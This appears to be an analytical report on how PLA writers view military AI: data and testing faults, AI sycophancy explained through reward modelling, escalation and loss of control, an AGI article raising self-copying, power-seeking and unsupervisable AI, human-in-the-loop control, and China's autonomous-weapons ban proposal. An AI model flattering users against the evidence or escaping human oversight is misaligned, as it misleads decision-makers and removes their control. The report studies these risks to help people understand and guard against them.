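Many PLA authors also see users as a source of failure. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that because a model cannot take responsibility, its users must ask suitable questions and understand its limits. Others propose standard courses, a library of example cases, and temporary postings to large civilian projects where officers can practice working with AI. Related research adapts the display to the user, for example by showing how uncertain a recommendation is.

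Training officers to use AI may be harder if they lack the skills that AI is supposed to support. An officer who cannot judge a situation alone, for example, is poorly placed to notice errors in an AI system's assessment of it. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises.

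A *PLA Daily* article of 18 May 2026 criticised units for having too little trust in new unmanned and intelligent equipment, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. It said some units did not study how the equipment worked, or stored it away like treasure. It urged commanders to improve their technical knowledge and use the equipment boldly. The article did not name the units or indicate how common the problem was, which is typical of criticism in the military press.

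Officers may also trust AI too much. The writers Bresnick reviewed had already warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Officers therefore need good tests that show which tasks a system does well, rather than general advice to trust AI more or to trust it less.

### Weak standards and testing

The papers from 2020 to 2022 describe Chinese testing as underdeveloped. The writers Bresnick cites said that the PLA lacked adequate standards for data, deep learning and unmanned vehicles, and one said that combat systems were being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions". They also noted problems that any military would face. No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, tests are expensive, and some are dangerous.

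Chinese military writers recommended standard datasets, better simulations and special testing facilities for unmanned equipment. Several also wanted manufacturers to test each component before connecting it to others. A drone that flies well alone might still collide with other drones in a swarm, so it would need a second test as part of the group.

Language models are harder to evaluate than target-recognition software, which can be scored by counting the tanks it finds and misses. A model's battle plan usually can't be checked against a single correct plan. Gao and colleagues report that the military has no unified way to evaluate base models, and that scores on general tests do not show whether a model can answer military questions or plan an operation. They propose several rounds of assessment, including ratings by military experts and a review of security risks.

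The shortage of combat data weakens both kinds of test. Engineers need realistic examples to train a system and a separate set to test it. If both sets come from the same exercises, a good score shows only that the system works in exercises.

### The *PLA Daily* article on AI sycophancy

On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily* discussed sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to tell users what they want to hear even when the facts contradict it. Expert ratings can make this fault worse. Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, quotes the article as calling it a "severe threat" to a military that relies more and more on automated systems. The article appeared on a Tuesday, one of the newspaper's two regular days for theory articles, so it may well be a theory article and carry no more authority than the others.

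The article blames training methods and human feedback. Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Gao and colleagues divide into three steps. Developers collect people's judgments of the model's answers, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

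In a common version, people see two answers, A and B, and choose the better one. The reward model gives them scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and developers fit the scores so that

probability that people choose A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Suppose answers A and B are equally accurate, but A agrees with an opinion in the question and people choose it 60 percent of the time. The formula then gives A a score about 0.4 higher than B's. The next step of training makes answers like A more frequent because the scores reward flattery, even though nobody asked for it. If the people judging the answers cannot check the facts, they may even prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

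A commander who expects an attack from the north might ask a model whether the latest intelligence supports his view. If seven reports point north and five point east, a sycophantic model might describe the seven in detail and dismiss the five as a probable feint. The commander would become more confident even though the evidence was nearly balanced. The answer might contain no invented facts, so checking it for hallucinations would not reveal the problem.

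*PLA Daily* describes a similar danger. In Liu's account, sycophantic systems reinforce users' prejudices, create information cocoons, and validate choices users have already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. The article identifies this risk in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming, and predicts more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage. Commanders who trust the system too much may also review its output less carefully, which makes errors harder to find and gradually weakens independent judgment.

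PLA Daily recommended better algorithms, stronger institutional oversight and training in critical thinking. For sensitive tasks, it also proposed more specific checks:

- The system should display its basic assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, alternative scenarios and the level of risk.
- People should review the output before anyone makes a decision.
- Different models should check each other's results.
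- A human should make the final decision.

The first check looks the most useful. In the example above, it would bring the five eastern reports back to the commander's attention. But a sycophantic model could still choose weak counter-evidence, so someone would have to compare its list with the original reports. Cross-checking has a similar weakness, because two models trained in the same way may both agree with the commander if they receive his opinion along with the question. The check would be stronger if the second model received the reports without his opinion.

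Human review also depends on the reviewer, since a junior officer may be as likely as the software to agree with a commander. The commander's final decision is the last check, but it offers little protection by itself because the model has been repeating the commander's own belief.

The problem could arise in Aiwu, a command assistant whose development was led by Gao and colleagues' laboratory. Aiwu was in concept development and pilot use when they described it in 2024. It uses commanders' evaluations to improve over time, which is a sensible response to a model that does not understand military language. But if commanders rate an answer highly because it supports their plans, this feedback will teach the system to support their plans. Gao and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. One precaution would be to collect ratings after an exercise, when the outcome is known, and from someone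 other than the commander who asked the question.

### How the list changed after large language models

Bresnick's sample ends in late 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, so it gives a fairly clear picture of Chinese concerns before language models became widely known.

| Fault | Bresnick (texts from 2020–2022) | Takagi (2023) | Wang and colleagues (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce or unlabeled data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
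| Enemy deception | Decoys, camouflage, adversarial samples | Camouflage and false data | Fake signals, maps and videos |
| Tampering | Poisoned data, altered algorithms | Contaminated data | Backdoors, malicious code |
| Opaque reasoning | A central theme | Little discussion | Not a separate theme |
| Invented answers | No | "Random" answers from ChatGPT | Hallucination |
| Narrowed information | No, though automation bias appears | No | Information cocoons |
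| Poor AI literacy | Outside the study's scope | No | A central theme |
| Weak testing | A central theme | No | Not a separate theme |

Authors continued to raise the older concerns about data and deception, and in 2026 they added sycophancy to the newer ones. The newer concerns are mostly about how a system's output affects the person who reads it. A system that generates text can misidentify a ship, as a missile guidance program can, but it can also give a commander a persuasive argument that the ship is hostile. Authors still recommend more data and better algorithms, and they now also want displays that show counter-evidence and officers who question what they read.

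Some of the differences in the table come from how the studies were done. Poor AI literacy looks new in 2024 partly because Bresnick chose not to analyze personnel problems. The three studies also used different kinds of text, and a technical journal is more likely than a newspaper to discuss testing standards. If a fault is missing from one column, that doesn't mean authors had stopped worrying about it. Gao and colleagues were still writing about opaque reasoning and weak evaluation in 2024. The appearance of hallucination is firmer evidence of change, because both Takagi's articles and the later ones tie the problem to language models.

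Political unreliability is a possible fault that is almost absent from all three studies. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles or reports specifically about making AI "politically reliable", although civilian regulators had issued several rules on AI-generated content during the same period. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems are politically sound. Gao and colleagues, writing outside the 16 journals that Wang and colleagues covered, warn that base models trained on public civilian data may express unsuitable values. They recommend regular checks on the content of a model's output and the leaning of its military language.

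Such checks could conflict with the advice on sycophancy. *PLA Daily* recommends that AI systems show commanders the evidence against their own conclusions. Some of that evidence will be politically unwelcome, such as signs that a unit is less ready for war than its officers have reported.

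## Loss of control and escalation

Chinese writers use the phrase loss of control (*shikong*) for cases in which people can no longer direct what happens. They consider these cases worse than a commander trusting a flattering model or firing at a decoy on its advice, since he is still in charge of his forces. They apply the phrase to weapons, crises and AI systems more capable than today's. A remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

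### A weapon, a crisis or an advanced AI system

A weapon is out of control when it acts against its operator's intent. Takagi found concerns about this danger in *PLA Daily*'s 2023 theory articles. One article called for preventing flaws in design and manufacture, and warned against completely separating a weapon from human control. Others warned that a system without ethics or empathy might kill innocent people indiscriminately. Even a weapon without intelligence can be out of control, such as a drone that loses its radio link and keeps attacking. Better engineering or a reliable way to disable the drone would help.

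A crisis can get out of control even if every weapon works as ordered. Suppose two navies program their drones to return fire at once. A single shot could set off a battle before either government hears of it. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had this kind of danger in mind when they wrote that large-scale military use of AI would make crises more uncertain and harder to control. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick 2024) quotes them, along with PLA Air Force writers who make the same point. An off switch on each drone would help little, since neither navy would want to use it first. Slower rules of engagement and a working telephone line between the two governments would help more.

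Loss of control can also mean that an advanced AI system pursues its own course, as in TC260's safety framework, which describes a scenario where AI copies itself and seeks power. In the military press, Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, ask whether people could supervise a machine more intelligent than they are. An off switch may fail here too, because a capable enough system could anticipate that people would use it.

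One kind of loss of control can lead to another, as when a stray drone starts a crisis. But the use of *shikong* ("loss of control") in an article about drones is not evidence that the author worries about superhuman AI.

### The escalation argument

Many Chinese specialists conclude that military AI makes wars more likely to start or grow without anyone intending it. Different authors supply different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

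1. AI shortens the time people have to decide and pushes armed forces to delegate decisions to machines.
2. Unmanned weapons make losses cheaper, so governments use force more readily.
3. Each side misreads what the other's systems are doing or could do.
4. Fighting therefore starts or spreads although neither government wanted it to.

The first premise is that competition can give a military reason to delegate decisions to machines, even ones it distrusts. If one side can find and hit a target in a minute, an opponent who needs ten minutes to approve a reply may lose the weapons it meant to reply with. Some of the articles Takagi read warned that military operations could outpace political leaders. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 58 journal articles. In them, Chinese specialists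 worried that particular American systems (an AI-enabled anti-ship missile, automated hacking tools and decision-support software) could leave China less time to respond to an attack.

Faster machines could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile will land in 20 minutes and staff officers need 12 to interpret the radar data, which leaves 8 for a decision. Software that interprets the data in 2 minutes would leave 18. The extra time helps only if leaders use it to think and the enemy doesn't use similar software to attack faster. The Chinese analysts surveyed in *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) list shorter decision times among both the benefits and the dangers of AI.

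In a September 2024 *PLA Daily* article quoted by Wang and colleagues, Pei Shuai, Shi Haiming and Huo Jianglei argue that autonomous weapons would weaken the factors that deter "an individual hegemonic country" from intervening in other regions, presumably because fewer of its soldiers would die. The unnamed country is evidently the United States, but the reasoning would apply equally to the PLA. Indeed, the specialists in CSET's sample counted the lower cost of deploying force among AI's advantages.

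When a drone is shot down, no crew dies, so the government that sent it can more easily choose not to retaliate. Unmanned weapons might therefore cause more clashes but make each one less likely to grow. The argument that they lead to escalation is incomplete without a reason why a small clash would become a large one.

Misreading the other side's AI could lead to escalation. Yuan notes that because AI systems are opaque, neither side can accurately predict what the other's will do, which is especially dangerous in a crisis. There is some evidence that misreading already happens. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes based on outdated or inaccurate projections, and compared this with Cold War fears of a "missile gap". These errors matter more because the United States is central to how Chinese strategists see military AI, according to *The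 US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025).

Rong and Hu also consider the opposite argument, that AI will prevent wars by giving leaders better intelligence. They base it on the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars come from mistaken assessments of strength or will. They accept that very capable AI would reduce miscalculation, but reply that not all wars come from it, that unpredictable systems create new uncertainty, and that precise predictions may make leaders overconfident enough to gamble.

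Misreading an enemy doesn't always lead to war, since a government that overrates its enemy might back down. According to Rong and Hu, it might instead attack if AI favors offense over defense, because striking first would then be the best way to defend itself.

The authors Bresnick reviewed describe several ways AI could start a conflict or make one escalate out of control. Countries racing to field AI could deploy systems before testing them properly, and a malfunction could set off a conflict. Autonomous weapons might keep responding to one another's attacks, which one paper calls "infinite escalation". Automated cyberattacks could spread in a similar way. Many of the authors also thought AI would make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear.

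This conclusion conflicts with PLA doctrine. A clash between drones normally becomes a war only if leaders keep giving orders, and Chinese military theory is fairly confident that they can stop in time. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an official PLA text, emphasizes controlling escalation. Guidance from 2013 even stated that measured escalation can help achieve political goals. Chinese theorists are less confident about controlling a nuclear conflict. Bresnick sees no sign that the specialists' worries will soon change official guidance.

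China's conduct in past crises gives those worries some support. Chinese officials cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the balloon incident of 2023, they did not answer calls from the US defense secretary. The two militaries resumed communication in late 2023, but an AI system's error would be harder to correct if either side stopped answering.

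The premises about speed and misreading are stronger than the one about losses being easier to accept. All of them rest mainly on reasoning about future wars, so they give grounds for caution but no estimate of how much AI raises the risk.

### Why studies disagree about Chinese concern

CSET, Bresnick and Takagi all found Chinese concern about escalation, but Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications paid little attention to escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The four studies covered different years and, more importantly, different kinds of writing.

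| Study | Texts | Where they appeared | How the researchers chose them | Finding on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 articles, 2016–2020 | Journals; authors from the PLA, defense industry and leading universities | To assess arguments about military capabilities and strategic stability | AI raises the risk of miscalculation and escalation |
| Bresnick | 59 articles, 2020–2022 | Mostly PLA, defense-industry and government journals | Keywords that included "deterrence" and "strategic stability" | Untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars |
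| Takagi | About 370 articles, 2023 | *PLA Daily* theory pages | Every theory article of the year | Unintended first strikes; crises that outrun leaders |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 journals, plus military and state news media | Journals by snowballing, news by keyword | Little attention |

The choice of journals probably explains most of the disagreement. The 16 journals in the last study include *Acta Automatica Sinica*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, but no journals of international relations. An engineer writing in one of them about dividing targets among drones has little reason to discuss how a crisis might spread.

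Chinese scholars were still debating the subject elsewhere during those months. Yuan cites a 2024 article by Guo Cuiping and Liu Meijun in *Strategic Decision Research* on how military AI changes the balance between offense and defense. He also cites a spring 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao in *Global Review* on how American military AI affects strategic stability between China and the United States. Neither journal is among the 16.

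Wang and colleagues also searched *PLA Daily*, which published Rong and Hu's article in the middle of the period they studied. The article discusses both escalation and uncontrollable AI, but Wang and colleagues do not list it in their references. They do quote Pei, Shi and Huo on the lower threshold for force, but in a passage about adversaries adopting AI. Their finding of "little attention" therefore depends partly on what their search missed and how they classified what it found.

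The studies also measured different things. Bresnick writes that almost all the papers he reviewed that discussed escalation expected AI to make it harder to control. That could be true even if most military papers on AI never mention escalation. Wang and colleagues compared PLA writing with Western writing, in which these dangers come up often.

Interest within the PLA may also have declined. The translator of Rong and Hu's article observes that military writing in 2025 and 2026 moved toward practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's AI models. Wang and colleagues suggest other explanations: PLA researchers may not appreciate the risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians. The civilian articles that Yuan cites fit the last explanation. Establishing a decline would require running the same search in the same journals over several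 years.

Chinese specialists' concern about escalation is well documented, and the most recent study mainly shows that it is rare in engineering journals. The study's finding on uncontrolled AI is more convincing, because loss of control in Takagi's sample was mostly about weapons and crises, and some writers in the sample thought AI could not surpass human intelligence before a technological "singularity". The finding on weapons of mass destruction is even stronger, because Bresnick and Takagi do not report that worry from military authors, and CSET's main findings mention only a fear that Chinese AI advances could spread abroad. TC260, a civilian body, does cover the subject.

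### The *PLA Daily* article on AGI

The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI) can also mean "general-purpose AI", which has led to confusion about Beijing's plans. The meaning is clear in Rong and Hu's article of 21 January 2025, where an editor's note defines AGI as intelligence comparable to that of humans.

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the College of Joint Operations of China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Their backgrounds make the article more interesting than an anonymous commentary, but don't make it policy. It ran in the newspaper's military forum as part of a long-running column on intelligentized warfare.

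Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do much more than improve existing weapons, because it would also speed up science and technology. They expect this to change warfare more than mechanization or informatization did. They don't expect AGI to end war, which they see as rooted in a "human nature" that machines can't fully reproduce.

Besides overconfidence and the incentive to strike first, they name several dangers:

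- Countries that lag behind might field immature AGI weapons, which would spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical ones.
- AGI could fake battlefield information and shape public opinion so well that whoever controls it also controls a population's will to fight.
- People might be unable to supervise a system more intelligent than they are. Rong and Hu cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one.

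Rong and Hu also describe a dilemma about deterrence: AGI frightens an enemy less if people keep the authority to fire, but giving up that authority lets machines decide who lives and who dies. They cite a wargame study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. The translator identifies it as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). The result is a good reason not to give a language model launch authority. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since the study tested ordinary language models in a game.

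In their brief recommendations, Rong and Hu say that AI must remain under human control and oversight and must be "aligned" with human values. They say the PLA should study AGI to avoid falling behind, learn to cooperate with it, and prepare for an enemy's surprise attack using it. They propose no tests, no method of shutting a system down and no agreement with other countries.

They doubt that people could control a more intelligent machine, yet they recommend human control. They also want China to keep up with AGI while being cautious about it, but they don't explain what China should do if caution meant falling behind. In the accompanying editor's afterword, Ye Chaoyang leans toward keeping up, writing that nobody can stop technological development and that those who see its potential will be better placed to win.

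The translator takes the article as evidence that people inside the PLA's institutions were treating AGI as a radically different kind of technology by January 2025. This is a fair reading of the views of its two well-placed authors and the editors who published it, but the translator found no visible follow-up, so the article is poor evidence of a settled institutional view. It does show that officers are allowed to discuss losing control of advanced AI publicly, which makes it harder to explain their colleagues' silence by censorship alone.

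### AI in nuclear command, warning and delivery

The Chinese debate about AI and nuclear weapons covers more than launch decisions, since AI could also help to detect an attack, advise leaders, carry their orders or guide the weapons. An annotated bibliography of Chinese publications by the European Leadership Network (2023) lists command and control, decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons systems among Chinese interests. This interest does not mean that China has such systems, and Yuan found very little public information on how far it has brought AI into its nuclear forces. Chinese authors often discuss the question by looking at American and Russian programs.

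AI is attractive for early warning because it can process satellite and radar data quickly and spot threats that people might miss. But disguised launchers and poisoned training data could also mislead it, and a third party might have poisoned the data. Leaders would have only minutes to find the mistake in a false alarm about a nuclear attack.

In military command, AI could combine information from many sources, compare possible responses and help defend networks against hackers. The Chinese analysts in Yuan's survey worry about errors that nobody can predict or explain, and about leaders who miscalculate under time pressure or rely on compromised data. Their trust in AI remains fairly low, and they insist that people keep a central role.

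AI could improve the guidance of nuclear delivery systems, help them resist jamming and let missile launchers operate with more autonomy. The objections are ethical and practical, since an autonomous nuclear weapon that got out of control could do irreparable harm. Yuan reports some agreement among Chinese experts that no nuclear-armed state clearly intends to give its nuclear weapons such autonomy. They expect AI to matter more in the systems around the weapons than in the weapons themselves, and more in conventional forces than in nuclear ones.

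An AI system can threaten nuclear stability without being connected to a nuclear weapon. China's deterrent depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and AI could put that ability in doubt even if it doesn't help an enemy find every launcher. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an enemy can find and destroy half of them, 50 survive. If AI helps the enemy destroy 90, the remaining 10 might not get past missile defenses, which AI could also improve. Chinese analysts fear that American surveillance could locate China's land- and sea-based forces with AI's help, and that precise conventional missiles could then destroy them.

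Escalation could also result from "entanglement", the use of the same radars, satellites and communication networks by both conventional and nuclear forces. If the United States bombed such a network to stop conventional missiles, Chinese leaders might think it was preparing to destroy their nuclear arsenal. They would then be under pressure to use those weapons before losing them. Faster targeting would leave both sides less time to recognize the misunderstanding.

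Despite these risks, Yuan finds that Chinese experts are generally confident that overall strategic stability can last, because current uses of AI are limited and nuclear states protect their forces by hardening bases, hiding launchers and building spares. Whether they are right depends largely on whether states can keep launchers hidden as surveillance improves. AI-assisted surveillance threatens concealment most directly, while hardened bases and spare launchers would still help after an enemy had found them.

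A rule that people must decide on nuclear use, which Xi and US President Biden both affirmed in November 2024, would not settle that contest or keep AI out of the warning systems that inform the decision.

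## Human control over military AI

In Chinese military writing, human control means that a commander makes the final decision and answers for the result. AI may sort sensor data and draft plans, but the commander chooses which plan to use. Writers in *PLA Daily* have taken this position since at least 2018, when one called the human the "leading factor" in war, according to Lim. In 2025 another argued that AI cannot settle who holds authority in a command, because only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

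A person can be responsible for an outcome he did not decide, as when a ship's captain has to answer for a collision that happened while he was asleep. A person can also have the authority to decide but hardly use it, like an officer who approves every recommendation within a second. So a rule that gives the commander both the decision and the responsibility does not specify how much a machine may do before and after he decides.

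### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Specialists describe a person's role by his place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking:

- With a human in the loop, the system proposes a target and waits until a person approves the attack.
- With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without anyone supervising it.

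Suppose 20 attack drones will reach a ship in one minute, and an officer needs six seconds to check and approve each shot. If the officer is "in the loop", meaning he must approve every shot, the ship can fire only ten times, so at least ten drones get through. If he is "on the loop", the software can fire at all 20 without waiting for his approval while he looks for mistakes, such as a civilian aircraft among the targets. But if the gun fires two seconds after the software chooses a target, and he needs six seconds to recognize the aircraft, he will be too late to save it.

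Lim found all three terms in *PLA Daily*, usually in accounts of commanders who delegate limited autonomy to machines and keep the authority to intervene. This arrangement keeps a human on the loop. An author can therefore say that commanders have final authority without saying that they must approve each shot.

A *PLA Daily* article from New Year's Eve 2024 is similarly ambiguous. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps*, the *PLA Daily* article favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", with some human oversight. It also called for machines to analyze data and suggest actions, and for humans to make the final decisions. An army could use both models, but having AI execute a human plan leaves more room for a weapon to choose its own targets, since a plan rarely names every vehicle that soldiers will meet.

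### How often *PLA Daily* affirms the commander's authority

Lim measured how common this position is in more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He searched their full text for Chinese terms related to AI, command and Party control, which left about 57,000 articles. He then identified themes in these articles using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

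| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Affirmations as a share of AI coverage | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The shares in the last row are calculated from Lim's counts, on the assumption that every affirmation appeared in an article that was also counted as AI coverage. This assumption is probably correct, because Lim describes the affirmations as a subset of the articles on AI and command.

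The newspaper's growing coverage of AI accounts for most of the increase. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, about 117 articles would have affirmed the commander's authority in 2025, 36 fewer than the actual number. Lim also reports that the number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, almost matching the growth in affirmations. The affirmation was therefore probably only a little more common among articles linking AI to command in 2025 than in 2018.

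The figures support Lim's conclusion that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message. They give weaker support to his statement that the newspaper offers this reassurance "whenever" it discusses AI and command, because about 94 percent of the AI coverage in 2025 had no explicit affirmation. Much of that coverage, such as news about a new drone, may have had no reason to mention command, but Lim does not say how many articles discussed it.

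Keyword counts also contain errors. A search for "human-in-the-loop" could pick up an article that describes American practice or predicts that the human will soon leave the loop. It would miss an article that discusses the idea in unusual words. These errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but military jargon changes. If "human-in-the-loop" became fashionable after 2018, the count could rise without any change in authors' opinions. Lim presents the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways, not as a close reading of each article.

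### The professional argument and the political one

*PLA Daily* argues for leaving decisions to a human commander mainly on professional grounds. It says that someone must answer for killing and for defeat in war, and that a machine cannot because it can neither reflect on what it did nor be punished.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. They show that some person must be responsible, but a commander can be responsible for a decision he has delegated. He already answers for what his subordinates do, and could answer for a drone in the same way. The argument also needs the premise that it is unfair or useless to hold someone responsible for an action he could neither foresee nor prevent. That premise is plausible, but it would rule out only weapons that their commanders cannot predict or stop. It would still permit a predictable weapon that fires without requesting approval.

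Military authors often add that humans are better at command than AI. According to the New Year's Eve article, commanders can respond creatively and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI stays within the limits of its algorithms. This claim could become false as AI improves, but the argument from responsibility does not depend on it.

The political argument for human control is based on the Party's command of the army, which Xi's "Chairman Responsibility System" concentrates in his hands. A machine that decided when to attack would take that decision away from the Party, just as an officer who disobeyed orders would.

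Lim found the professional language far more common. Articles on this subject in his collection refer to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command well over 20 times as often as to Party leadership or political control. The ratio probably overstates the difference, because it is hard to write about a commander's authority without using the word "commander", whatever the author's motive. Lim also cautions that professional responsibility and Party control overlap in the PLA. Officers who defend the commander's role may be protecting their own standing from political leaders as well as algorithms.

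The professional and political arguments conflict when the Party distrusts its officers. The professional argument supports relying on the officer, while the political one supports relying on whatever carries out the Party's will most reliably, which might be software. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, PLA leaders could use AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty. Xi would still be a human in command, but with fewer people between him and the weapons.

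### The purges as a test of both arguments

Xi has removed many senior officers since July 2023, starting with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. China Leadership Monitor reports that nine more officers were dismissed at a Party meeting in October 2025, three months before the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones.

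Lim sees a contradiction in *PLA Daily* calling experienced commanders irreplaceable while Xi purges them and invests in AI. He draws on a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They argued that the leadership does not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for using AI as such a substitute.

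In principle, the purges do not weaken the professional argument for human control, because a newly promoted general can sign an order and face a court-martial just as his predecessor could. In practice, a commander's decision is a useful check on AI only if he can recognize bad advice and dares to reject it. An officer who has seen his superiors purged may find it safer to follow the software's recommendation, since he can blame it if the operation fails. He would also be easily swayed by the flattering systems that *PLA Daily* warned about in June 2026.

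The political argument fits Xi's conduct better. *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, from the American research center CSIS, describes his aim as a PLA absolutely subordinate to the Party. It predicts that the purges will damage readiness for some years but produce a more politically reliable force. If that is his aim, Xi has accepted the loss of experienced commanders, and AI could reduce the effect of that loss.

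Whether AI can do so depends on the system. Lim argues that false reports by frightened officers would do little harm to software that works mainly from sensors, such as a program that tracks submarines, but more harm to command systems, which need information about readiness, supplies and personnel. The CMC evidently knows about the false reports. In its disciplinary regulations of late 2025, it warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* mentioned fabricated data six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

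The most serious objection to Lim's account is that Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, almost six years before this series of purges began. The program therefore cannot have started as a replacement for the officers he later removed. Xi may since have come to see it that way, but Lim infers this from the two policies and has no statement by Xi to support it. Lim writes only that AI "may" be Xi's wager.

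The loss of experience may also be smaller than Lim suggests. China Leadership Monitor found that Xi rarely dismissed operational commanders in two earlier waves of purges, possibly because he needed their expertise. The investigation of Liu, the PLA's top operational commander, is a clear exception. Joel Wuthnow, whom Lim cites, considers the disruption temporary and expects better-credentialed commanders in the late 2020s. He worries instead that they will have less standing to push back when Xi is too optimistic about a war.

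Nouwens adds that PLA researchers themselves see AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect because of political risk, bias, unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people. For now, then, AI can give inexperienced officers more help but cannot do their jobs. The quality of those officers therefore matters more to human control, because they still have to judge that help.

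The purges therefore suggest that Xi values political reliability enough to weaken the people on whom human control depends, but they are poor evidence that he plans to hand command to machines.

### What China would ban

Chinese diplomats have defined unacceptable autonomous weapons in papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes that states prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics: it is lethal, acts without human control, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves beyond human expectations. *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces a 2018 Chinese proposal that lists the same five characteristics.

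The 2022 paper proposes a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so a weapon that lacks even one falls outside it. For example, the ban would not cover a drone that circles over a battlefield, identifies military vehicles with its camera and attacks them without human approval, if its operator can recall it by radio at any time.

| Characteristic in China's definition | Does the recallable drone have it? |
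|---|---|
| Lethality: a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably not, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination: no way to stop the operation once it starts | No |
| Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it attacks only what it identifies as military vehicles |
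| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its software stays fixed during the mission |

The drone has only one of the five characteristics for certain, so China's proposal would not ban it and might even class it as acceptable. Under the proposal, an acceptable weapon may have a "high degree of autonomy" if it is always under human control, meaning that it is used securely and reliably, complies with the laws of war and can be suspended at any time. A human on the loop is enough, and the proposal does not require a person to approve each attack.

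The definition sets no minimum time for a person to react, so the power to recall the drone might be of little use. If the drone strikes three seconds after identifying a target and the operator needs ten seconds to notice a mistake, he can prevent later wrong attacks but not the first.

If the enemy jams the radio and the drone keeps attacking, the operator can no longer stop it, so it fails the test for an acceptable weapon. But it still distinguishes between targets and its software does not evolve, so the ban does not cover it either. The proposal therefore does not clearly classify it. This gap matters because jamming is common in war and gives armed forces a reason to build drones that can fight without a radio link.

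China's proposed ban is narrower still because it would cover only weapons that kill indiscriminately. The laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and few commanders would want a weapon that might attack their own troops. The ban would therefore mostly cover weapons that armed forces already have good reasons to avoid.

Gerald Mako reaches a similar conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that the cumulative test excludes many systems China is developing, even though some might fail to distinguish civilians from combatants in a crowded area. He adds that partial human involvement makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an unlawful attack. That is a problem for the professional argument in *PLA Daily*, which depends on a commander who can be held to account.

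A narrow ban may be easier to agree on, and the Chinese diplomats warned that a general prohibition could undermine states' legitimate defense. They described their list as "not limited to" the five characteristics and invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But if a weapon had to meet every item on the list, a longer list would ban fewer weapons. China's proposal would still regulate weapons outside the ban, but loosely, since each country would choose its own measures and how to carry them out.

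The definition remains a proposal without legal force. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and three others voted against, and China and eight others abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. In the article, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

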